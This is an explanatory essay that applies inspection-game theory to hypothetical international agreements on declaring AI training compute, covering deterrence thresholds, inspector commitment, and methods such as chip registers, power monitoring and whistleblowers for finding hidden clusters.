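# Inspection Games and the Incentive to Cheat on AI Compute Declarations

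## What a compute declaration regime asks of states

A declaration regime for AI compute is an agreement under which states report their large AI clusters, or the training runs they carry out on them, and accept checks on the reports. Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. If one did, inspectors could visit the sites each member declared, and soon after signing, each member would have to decide whether to build another cluster without declaring it.

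Analysts usually model such a choice as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited means checks a party that may gain by breaking a rule. Game theorists have developed these models for arms control since the 1960s. Their implications for AI depend on what the state has promised, and two published designs differ widely on this. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) sketches an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other of large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban such runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival.

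### Counting compute

Developers make a modern AI model through training runs, in which chips process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The size of a run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Scher and colleagues use the term "training run" broadly, to cover both the long first phase, called pre-training, and the later, usually smaller rounds of post-training that refine a finished model.

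Chips differ in speed, so a treaty needs a common unit of computing power. The H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of newer chips may contain far fewer chips than its size in H100-equivalents.

Large clusters are fairly easy to count. Frontier development takes thousands of AI chips, which are expensive (sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and come from a concentrated supply chain, so an authority can track new ones from the factory. Daley also points to the facility, which draws power and needs cooling and heavy networking, and notes that a large run leaves evidence while it is still under way. He places clusters between two older objects of arms control, the missile silo and the fermenter. A silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while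 a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A training cluster is as conspicuous as heavy industry, but nobody can tell from outside whether it is serving customers, analysing intelligence or training the next model.

The parties care about capability, and compute becomes a less accurate proxy for it over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a state could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the operations. Daley notes that reasoning models can also gain abilities from extra computation during use, with no new training run to declare. Both designs would therefore need regular revision.

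### The parts of a regime

Every version needs a threshold, because no inspector can watch every computer. Daley leaves the number open. Under his agreement, states would have to declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation on covered chips and let others monitor it. Runs that met these conditions would be allowed, so development could continue, but the parties could no longer surprise each other.

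The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, which also applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban's threshold is below the compute used for models that were already public when they wrote.

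The draft also limits hardware directly by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. This is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow on any unmonitored machine. The times below, which assume that the chips average half their rated speed, show how well the two sets of limits fit together.

| Limit in the MIRI draft | Size of run | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
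|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring begin | 10^22 FLOP | about 15 days |
| Ceiling for post-training | 10^23 FLOP | about 5 months |
| Ceiling for all training | 10^24 FLOP | about 4 years |

The hardware limit works for large amounts of compute but is less effective for small ones. A state that wanted to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in a month would need about 780 H100-equivalents, or roughly $24 million of chips at the 2025 price. Inspectors would therefore be looking for a small cluster. A higher threshold would mean looking for a much larger one, but it would also permit more compute.

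The regime also asks states for the declaration itself and the records behind it. In Daley's account, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident logs, which show whether anyone has altered them. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. Scher and colleagues want the inventory to include chips already in circulation as well as new production. Some critics object that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world total. This seems right for a threshold as low as theirs.

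A regime also needs inspections to check declarations against the actual facilities. If evidence pointed to a breach, Daley's secretariat could ask for managed access, which is a visit under agreed conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The MIRI draft starts with continuous physical access to the chips and would relax it as engineers develop reliable monitoring devices. How much access is enough has always been partly a political question. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley recounts that each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt was tolerable. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed on-site inspection.

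Finally, the regime requires states to respond to breaches. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant violation and on the consequences, such as tighter inspection or suspended market access. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, but would also allow states to disrupt a forbidden project by other means.

Daley acknowledges that all of this assumes a bargain worth keeping. A state that expects a small lead to fade has reason to trade secrecy for warning, but one that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to sign. A government can also join in good faith and change its mind about the value of a lead two years later, even though its obligations have not changed.

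### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are not close to signing either text. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for theirs does not exist. Washington and Beijing have instead agreed on a way to talk. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The US kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

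Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two points from the Chinese side. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the White House did not define an incident. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither measure includes verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than arms control.

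Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unresolved issues appear to be import duty cuts and the fate of a tariff truce. No state has yet committed to counting its chips for another.

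### Three ways to break the agreement

If the agreement existed, a state could cheat without building anything, by misusing a cluster it had declared. Inspectors would know where the cluster was and how many chips it held, but the state could pass off a forbidden training run as permitted work, such as answering customers' requests with an existing model. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work inside a facility that may also do sensitive work they have no right to see.

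A hidden cluster, meaning an undeclared group of AI chips large enough to fall under the agreement, poses a different problem. Logs from declared sites contain no entry for it, however good they are, and inspectors cannot ask for access to a building they do not know about. Daley calls this a detection problem. Inventories help if chips have gone missing from the count, and so do outside signs such as power use.

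A state could also spread one run over many sites, each apparently too small to matter. The 780 H100-equivalents in the example above would fit into 49 sites of 16. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, since someone has to add up computation across firms and borders and work out who is directing it. Scher and colleagues try to close the gap by defining a cluster broadly. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total (faster than an ordinary internet connection), or if they work on a task together. This definition makes the scattered run illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

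As algorithms improve, a training run below the compute threshold can produce a model that the threshold was meant to prevent. This defeats the agreement's purpose without breaching it. Inspectors would therefore find no violation, but states would have a reason to renegotiate the threshold.

From here on, the main case is the hidden cluster. A declaration regime invites this violation most directly because it depends on a list of what states declare. The decision is also unusually simple, since a state either builds the cluster or does not, and this is the violation rivals are most likely to suspect. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood the stakes. They also expect that if the regime relies on voluntary reporting, China will assume the United States is hiding chips,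 and the United States will assume the same of China.

### Players, payoffs and a train ticket

Ticket checks on a train illustrate most of the game theory needed here. The players are the passenger and the railway's inspector. A strategy is a player's plan. The passenger can buy a ticket or ride without one, and the inspector can check that passenger or walk past. A payoff is what a player ends up with once both have acted. Suppose a ticket costs €4, a passenger without one pays €60 if checked, and each check costs the railway €3 in staff time.

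No pair of fixed plans for the railway and its passengers is stable. If the inspector checked everyone, everyone would buy a ticket. The checks would then catch nobody, and the railway would save money by stopping them. But once it stopped, passengers would ride free, and checking would be worthwhile again.

A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the inspector checks one passenger in fifteen, riding free costs €60 ÷ 15 = €4 on average, the same as the fare, so the passenger has no reason to prefer paying or riding free. If one passenger in twenty rides free, a check brings in €60 ÷ 20 = €3 on average, which just covers its cost, so the inspector has no reason to check more or less. These two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

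In the compute case the passenger becomes the inspected state and the railway becomes the inspector, which may be the rival government or a body acting for both. In a mutual agreement each state plays both parts. Three quantities describe the temptation:

- The gain from cheating, *G*, is what a state gains by cheating undetected, compared with complying. For the passenger it is the €4 fare.
- The penalty, *P*, is what a state loses if its cheating comes to light, compared with complying. For the passenger it is €56, because the €60 replaces a fare of €4.
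- The detection probability, *p*, is the chance that the inspector finds a violation in time to answer it.

Detecting cheating in time matters more for states than for railways. An inspector who catches a fare-dodger at the last stop still collects the €60 penalty. But Daley writes that if a government learns of a secret training run only after the rival has finished the model and copied it, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

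The deterrence threshold is the lowest detection probability at which complying is better than cheating. In the simplest model it is *G*/(*G*+*P*), which is one in fifteen in the train example. The railway can calculate this because it sets both the fare and the fine, but nobody has observed the gain from cheating or the penalty for a hidden cluster. Payoff numbers in examples about compute are therefore illustrative, and a conclusion that depends on one particular choice of them deserves little trust.

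## The basic inspection game

Inspection games came out of US arms control research. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) recounts that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game theorists to study inspections in the early 1960s. The first true inspection game in the open literature was probably Melvin Dresher's, published in 1962, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). In Dresher's game, an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods, and an opponent who can count the visits intends to break the rules once. Dresher had a nuclear test ban in mind, which remained the field's main subject until about 1968. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes how researchers then turned to the statistics of nuclear accounting because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and from 1985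 to new problems raised by treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

### Two choices, four outcomes

In the simplest version, each side makes one choice without seeing the other's. The inspector decides whether to inspect, and the state decides whether to comply or cheat. When the concern is a hidden cluster, inspecting means searching for it, for instance by following up an unexplained power connection or asking to see a suspicious building. For now, the model leaves out false accusations against a complying state. It also leaves out the inspector's own temptation to cheat.

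The gain from cheating, *G*, and the penalty, *P*, describe the state's side. The inspector's side needs four more quantities:

- *c* is the cost of an inspection.
- *d* is the chance that an inspection finds a violation if there is one.
- *L* is the harm the inspector suffers from cheating it does not detect.
- *A* is the smaller harm it suffers from cheating it does detect.

Even detected cheating harms the inspector, because the agreement has failed to prevent a violation. The difference *L* − *A* is the harm the inspector avoids by detecting the violation.

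The table gives the payoffs first in symbols and then for the illustrative values *G* = 6, *P* = 4, *c* = 1, *d* = 0.8, *L* = 15 and *A* = 5. Payoffs are set to zero for the outcome in which the state complies and the inspector spends nothing.

| | State complies | State cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | Inspector: −*c* = −1<br>State: 0 | Inspector: −*c* − *dA* − (1−*d*)*L* = −8<br>State: (1−*d*)*G* − *dP* = −2 |
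| **Inspector does not inspect** | Inspector: 0<br>State: 0 | Inspector: −*L* = −15<br>State: *G* = 6 |

As in the train example, the two sides' preferences form a cycle. The state prefers to comply if it expects an inspection (0 versus −2) and to cheat if it does not (6 versus 0). The inspector prefers to inspect a state that cheats (−8 versus −15) and not to inspect one that complies (0 versus −1).

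Arms control officials and political scientists have often complained that such tables treat a state that has ratified the agreement as a likely cheat. Avenhaus replies that the analysis needs this assumption, because showing that compliance is the state's best choice requires working out what it would get by cheating.

### How much detection deters

Suppose the state expects the inspector to find a violation with probability *p*. If it cheats, it gains *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *P* with probability *p*. If it complies, it gets zero. Complying is therefore better when the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

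*pP* > (1 − *p*)*G*

Adding *pG* to both sides gives *p*(*G* + *P*) > *G*, so the state complies when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *P*)

This deterrence threshold is 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, in the example. At a detection probability of 50%, cheating is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average, so the state cheats. At 70% it is worth −1, so the state complies.

The detection probability is *p* = *xd*, where *x* is the probability that the inspector inspects and *d* is the probability that an inspection finds an existing violation. If inspections find 80% of violations, the inspector has to inspect 75% of the time to reach the threshold, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If inspections found only half of all violations, even constant inspection would not deter this state.

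The threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gain. It is 50% if the penalty equals the gain, 20% if the penalty is four times as large, and 80% if it is a quarter as large. A ratio is easier to guess than two separate amounts, which helps because Avenhaus and Krieger think analysts can often estimate payoffs only very roughly, or not at all. But the ratio differs between states, so no single detection probability is right for all of them. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, still wanted a single figure. The American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that "they are looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

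The threshold can be well short of certainty. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreement between two countries to hold back AI development, gives an example in which a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. In the simple model, that corresponds to a penalty about twice the gain. The same paper notes that a country cheating at this threshold would still succeed 68% of the time. Because deterrence works by influencing the decision to cheat, it gives little protection against a government that miscalculates or values the lead more than the inspector supposed. Stopping such a government as well requires a detection probability above the threshold.

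### Why some cheating remains

So far the detection probability has been fixed. In practice the inspector chooses how often to inspect and pays for each inspection. The best responses in the table form a cycle, so if the inspector cannot commit to an inspection rate, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies.

The state is indifferent when the detection probability is exactly 60%, so the inspector inspects with probability *x* = 75%. The inspector is indifferent when an inspection saves, on average, exactly what it costs. If the state cheats with probability *q*, an inspection finds a violation with probability *qd*, and each find avoids harm of *L* − *A*. Setting *qd*(*L* − *A*) equal to *c* gives

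*q* = *c*/(*d*(*L* − *A*))

In the example this is 1/(0.8 × 10), or 12.5%. The state cheats one time in eight.

The formula holds only when the result is below one and inspections are good enough to deter cheating. If an inspection cost more than 8 in the example, it would cost more than it could save even if the state were certain to cheat. The inspector would then never inspect, and the state would always cheat.

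The 12.5% makes more sense as a measure of the inspector's uncertainty, since a government does not decide at random whether to build a data centre. The inspector does not know exactly how much a particular government values a secret lead, and it estimates that one government in eight in this position would cheat.

Avenhaus compared the equilibrium with ticket checks in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. The model was roughly right about the frequency of checks, but it wrongly predicted that fines would just cover the cost of checking. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away, and that passengers' habits vary more than the model allows. One city's trams are weak evidence about governments, but the Munich figures are a reason to trust the equilibrium's inspection rate more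 than its cheating rate.

### Penalties that do not reduce cheating

The state's gain *G* and penalty *P* affect the inspection rate but not the state's cheating rate *q*, which depends on the inspector's costs and losses. If the parties raise the penalty from 4 to 9, the threshold falls to 6/15, or 40%. The inspector then needs to inspect only half the time, but the state still cheats 12.5% of the time.

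The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts two decisions. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the weather does not react. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who adjust their patrols to how drivers behave. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating the second problem like the first, and finds the fallacy in work on regulation and international sanctions. A follow-up article is titled *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990).

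In the example, the higher penalty raises the chance of an undetected violation from 5% to 7.5%, because detection falls from 60% to 40% and a larger share of the cheating succeeds. The inspector spends less on inspections but loses more to hidden clusters, and the two effects cancel exactly. On average, neither side is better or worse off than before.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for a treaty.

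Higher penalties fail to reduce cheating in the model only because the inspector responds by inspecting less. If the inspection rate stayed at 75% after the penalty rose to 9, cheating would be worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 9 = −3, and the state would stop cheating. If an inspectorate took years to change its schedule, a higher penalty would therefore deter cheating for years.

The result also holds only if inspections are good enough to deter cheating at the old penalty. Suppose an inspection finds only half of all violations. With a penalty of 4, the threshold is a 60% chance of detection, which the inspector can't reach even by always inspecting, so the state always cheats. With a penalty of 9, the threshold falls to 40%, which the inspector can reach by inspecting 80% of the time, and the cheating rate drops from 100% to 20%. This exception could matter a great deal for hidden clusters, since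 a single search may easily miss one.

The result also assumes that the penalty doesn't change the inspector's own payoffs. In the train example it does, because the railway keeps the fine. Doubling the fine from €60 to €120 makes each catch worth twice as much to the railway, and the share of passengers riding free falls from one in twenty to one in forty. Between states, a heavier penalty may have the opposite effect. Trade sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so heavier sanctions can make detection less attractive to the inspector. If sanctions raised *A* from 5 to 7, the cheating rate would rise from 12.5% to nearly 16%.

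Uncertainty about the other side changes the result less. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reaches the same conclusion in a model where neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and in another where both sides have more than two options. Other models of police and public reach different conclusions, and Tsebelis tries to explain why.

The practical danger for a compute treaty is that governments agree on severe sanctions and then spend less on inspectors because of them.

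### Committing in advance

The inspector can avoid the equilibrium with 12.5% cheating by announcing its mixed strategy in advance, as Maschler (1966) proposed in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. Later authors call this inspector leadership. The inspected party cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat.

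Suppose the inspector in the example commits to inspecting with probability 76%. The probability of detection is then 60.8%, and the expected payoff from cheating is slightly negative (about −0.08), so the state complies. The inspector inspects almost exactly as often as before, but the probability of cheating falls from 12.5% to zero.

This happens because an uncommitted inspector inspects only when it might find cheating, so the equilibrium has to contain enough cheating to make inspections worth their cost. An inspector that has committed to inspecting will do so even if it expects no cheating.

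Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the point for a general two-by-two game with these circular preferences, provided that the inspector does better when the state complies. The inspector can commit to exactly the threshold. The state is then indifferent between complying and cheating, but it complies in the only stable outcome, because otherwise the inspector could induce compliance by inspecting slightly more. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, treat leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

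Commitment also gives penalties something useful to do, as the example shows:

| Penalty | Inspector | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | free to change its mind | 75% | 12.5% | 1.88 |
| 9 | free to change its mind | 50% | 12.5% | 1.88 |
| 4 | committed | just over 75% | 0 | about 0.75 |
| 9 | committed | just over 50% | 0 | about 0.50 |

With a committed inspector, a higher penalty still doesn't change the cheating rate, which is now zero, but it reduces the number of inspections needed to keep it there. Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if the inspected party's equilibrium strategy is to comply, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. An ideal inspector would therefore inspect at the threshold rate and no more often.

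That would be unwise with real governments, because inspecting slightly too little is much worse for the inspector than inspecting slightly too much. An inspector that commits to 76% instead of 75% loses an extra 0.01. If it commits to 74%, which is below the threshold, the state cheats for certain and the inspector loses 9.8 on average. Since nobody knows *G* precisely, the inspector should leave a margin. If it thinks the gain might be 8 instead of 6, it needs to inspect about 83% of the time, which increases its loss by only 0.07 compared with inspecting 76% of the time.

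### Making the commitment believable

Announcing an inspection rate does not bind the inspector to it. If the commitment deters cheating, the inspector keeps paying for visits that find nothing, and a finance ministry will eventually question the spending. A state that expects inspections to be cut can plan its cluster around the cuts. The inspection rate therefore has to be hard for the inspector to lower unilaterally.

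One way is to write a quota into the treaty, such as the three annual visits that Moscow proposed in 1963 or the seven that Washington proposed. The probability of inspection under a quota depends on how many suspicious events occur. If instruments had recorded ten unexplained tremors in a year, three visits would have given each a 30% chance of inspection, and seven visits 70%. With a threshold of 60% and inspections that never missed, only the quota of seven would have been enough. Once a state has seen the inspector use its last visit of the year, it has no inspection to fear until January, which is one reason why games over several periods need their own analysis.

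Budgets can have a similar effect. Avenhaus and Krieger leave inspection costs out of the inspector's payoffs because, at the IAEA, the international community agrees on the frequency of inspections and provides the money accordingly. Prepaying for inspections brings *c* in the formula for *q* close to zero, and the cheating rate falls towards zero with it. But the funding could change in the next budget round, and prepayment doesn't remove the political consequences of a visit that offends a powerful government.

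The diplomatic damage an inspection can cause is an argument for a standing inspectorate that follows fixed rules. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes one for AI, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest facilities, and certain anomalies in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. The proposal defends automatic triggers by pointing to arms control treaties that let states demand a challenge inspection of a suspected violator. States have tended not to use this right when the suspect had a great power's support. A threat to inspect is less credible when it depends on a state's willingness to accuse another. Automatic triggers look like the most valuable part of the proposal for finding hidden clusters, since inspectors could make every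 routine visit without going near an undeclared building.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector notifies the other side of its procedures beforehand. This notice should include the probability of an inspection but not the outcome of the draw that decides whether one takes place. Otherwise the state will behave like the Munich passengers who saw the inspector coming.

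Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether an inspection takes place, with a probability the state can verify. Two governments could create the same kind of draw without trusting each other. The inspector first seals a secret number, and the state then publishes its own. If the last two digits of the sum are between 00 and 75, the inspector inspects, which gives a 76% chance of inspection. Neither side can steer the result, because the inspector fixed its number first and the state chose without seeing it. Only the inspector knows the outcome until the end of the period, when it reveals its number and the state can check that the inspector followed the draw.

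All these devices set how often the inspector looks. Deterrence depends on *p* = *xd*, and negotiators can write the inspection probability *x* into a treaty but not *d*, the chance that an inspection finds a violation. If a search has only a 30% chance of finding a well-hidden cluster, even a credible promise to search every time will not deter a state whose threshold is 60%.

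## How likely a hidden cluster is to be found

The chance that an inspection finds a violation is easiest to work out when inspectors have a list of places to check. Suppose a state declares *N* sites and *k* of the declarations are false, perhaps because a site holds more chips than the state reported. Inspectors visit *n* sites at random, and each visit settles whether the declaration is true. Their chance of catching at least one false declaration is

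*p* = 1 − [(*N*−*k*)/*N* × (*N*−*k*−1)/(*N*−1) × … × (*N*−*k*−*n*+1)/(*N*−*n*+1)]

The bracket contains one fraction per visit. Each fraction is the chance that the visit finds nothing wrong, given that the earlier visits found nothing.

With 50 sites, 5 false declarations and 10 visits, the first visit finds nothing with probability 45/50, the second with probability 44/49, and so on. The ten fractions multiply to 31%, so the inspectors have a 69% chance of catching the state. That would deter the state in the earlier example, whose threshold was 60%. If only one declaration is false, the formula reduces to *n*/*N*. Ten visits then give a 20% chance, and the inspectors need 30 visits to reach 60%. Inspectors can also miss a false declaration at a site they visit. If each visit had only an 80% chance of exposing one, the 69% would fall to 59%.

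### The fifty-first site

Now suppose the state reports all 50 sites truthfully and builds a fifty-first that it doesn't declare. No declaration on the list is false, so *k* is zero, every fraction equals one and *p* is zero. *p* would stay at zero even if inspectors visited all 50 sites every week. Better instruments at those sites wouldn't help directly either. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes sensors that measure the electric current flowing into a chip and can expose undeclared training, but only on chips that have a sensor.

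Checks on declared sites still matter, because without them a state could cheat there instead of building in secret. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a cheating state will take the route on which inspectors are least likely to catch it. A regime's overall detection probability is therefore roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters, deterrence depends on the 30%, and raising the 90% to 95% adds nothing to it.

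To find a hidden cluster, inspectors need evidence from elsewhere: chips missing from the count, an unexplained building or power supply, or a person who reports it.

### Counting the chips

Random sampling becomes useful again if inspectors sample from a list of chips instead of sites. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors verify the location and owner of randomly chosen AI chips, from the factory until their destruction. A chip that has gone to a hidden cluster won't be at its registered location. If 5,000 of a state's million registered chips have gone to a hidden cluster, each check has a 0.5% chance of picking one of them, so about 600 checks give a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip is missing.

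The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger cluster. The smaller one could reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates about 6 megawatts (MW) for 5,000 H100s, and the table's power figures are scaled from that estimate.

| Hidden cluster | Power draw | Share of a million registered chips | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip |
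|---|---|---|---|
| 780 H100s | about 1 MW | 0.08% | about 3,800 |
| 5,000 H100s | about 6 MW | 0.5% | about 600 |
| 100,000 H100s | about 120 MW | 10% | about 30 |

Even 3,800 checks would be manageable for a standing inspectorate. A single missing chip may have failed and been scrapped, so the register has to record disposals too.

Making the register complete is harder, though the prospects are good for new chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that an authority would need to watch. An agreement between the United States and China would have to include China's own chip factories, since sampling from the register can't reveal a chip that nobody registered.

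Chips already in use are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could retroactively work out where many of them are and who owns them. Public data would give inspectors only a partial starting point. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many chips the major owners hold, but it groups the rest under "Other" and has no full breakdown of them.

Trade records have so far revealed only a small part of the movement of chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the 2025 price. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the total, partly because it had only six months of government records.

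Comparing purchases with an inventory can reveal much more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's catalogue of the company's sites listed about 86,000. An inspector with a register would know which company to ask about the difference of about 50,000, though the difference doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

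Chips could also report where they are. Nvidia plans to require location checks from cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It has not given a start date. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. That would usually show which country a chip is in, but not which building.

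### Buildings and power

Satellite images can show a large building under construction, its cooling plant and its power lines, but not which chips are inside. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes a case in which even the plans were available. Construction was under way, mostly in Yiwu, where a large solar tower already stood. But there was no direct proof that China had the chips or would get them, and two senior Biden administration officials thought it had only about 25,000.

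This evidence is much more useful for finding large sites than small ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a site with 100,000 H100s as large and probably detectable. A site with 5,000 uses about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it. About 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW, and more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so most buildings found by searching for high power use would not be hidden clusters.

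Power use also becomes a weaker signal over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, a cluster with the computing power of today's 6 MW site would need only about 2.3 MW in two years. Some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which might stand out, but they doubt it would reliably distinguish an AI site if a government was trying to keep the site secret.

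### People

Large AI projects involve many people who could reveal them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the technical report for GPT-4, 529 in the one for Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one for Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres.

Inspectors can reach such people through whistleblower programmes, which offer confidential contact and perhaps rewards, or through interviews, which may expose a false story. Governments can also use their intelligence services. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies.

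Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a secret project has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A project of 100 people then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of being exposed by at least one of them, and a project of 50 has a 39% chance. Baker and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the engineering, so secret projects may need fewer people in future. A government can also choose people it trusts and watch them closely, which lowers the risk from all of them together. The 1% figure could easily be ten times too high for a small military project, and there is no good way to measure it in advance.

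### From a lead to a finding

A missing chip or an informant's tip gives inspectors a lead, but they may still need a challenge inspection of the suspected site to establish a violation. Once inside, they can look for AI chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. The size of the cluster matters much less at this stage than it did when they were looking for the site.

Baker and colleagues classify inspections for undeclared clusters as a supplement to other methods, because someone has to identify a suspicious site first. The probability of detection is therefore the chance that evidence leads to the right building multiplied by the chance that inspectors then get in and confirm the violation. If those chances are 50% and 80%, the probability of detection is 40%. A state might refuse entry, but Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a serious violation,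 as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### Why some researchers would follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI before it published its draft treaty, argue that monitors should concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for data centres, because a government that had 5,000 chips could probably keep the site housing them secret. They add that the chip supply chain has few factories to watch, and that chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. A search of data centres, they argue, would take inspectors into many buildings that have no AI chips and some that house classified government networks.

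Distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model, strengthens the case for counting chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split evenly across 20 data centres. They think a government would accept a 30% increase in cost to do this. Monitors looking for buildings would then have to find 6 MW sites instead of a single 120 MW site. Having more sites to find partly offsets this. If monitors had an independent 5% chance of noticing each site, they would have a 64% chance of noticing at least one of the 20. Splitting up the chips makes no difference to a chip count, because the same 100,000 are missing from the register.

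The argument is convincing for chips that leave the factory after the register opens, but weaker for chips that a government set aside earlier. For those earlier chips, searching for buildings may be the only physical check available. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and buildings, though they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

### Six layers of verification

Since every kind of evidence can fail, Baker and colleagues propose several layers of verification, each of which could in principle check the whole agreement by itself:

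1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Network taps, which record data passing between chips.
3. Sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use.
4. Whistleblower programmes.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. National intelligence.

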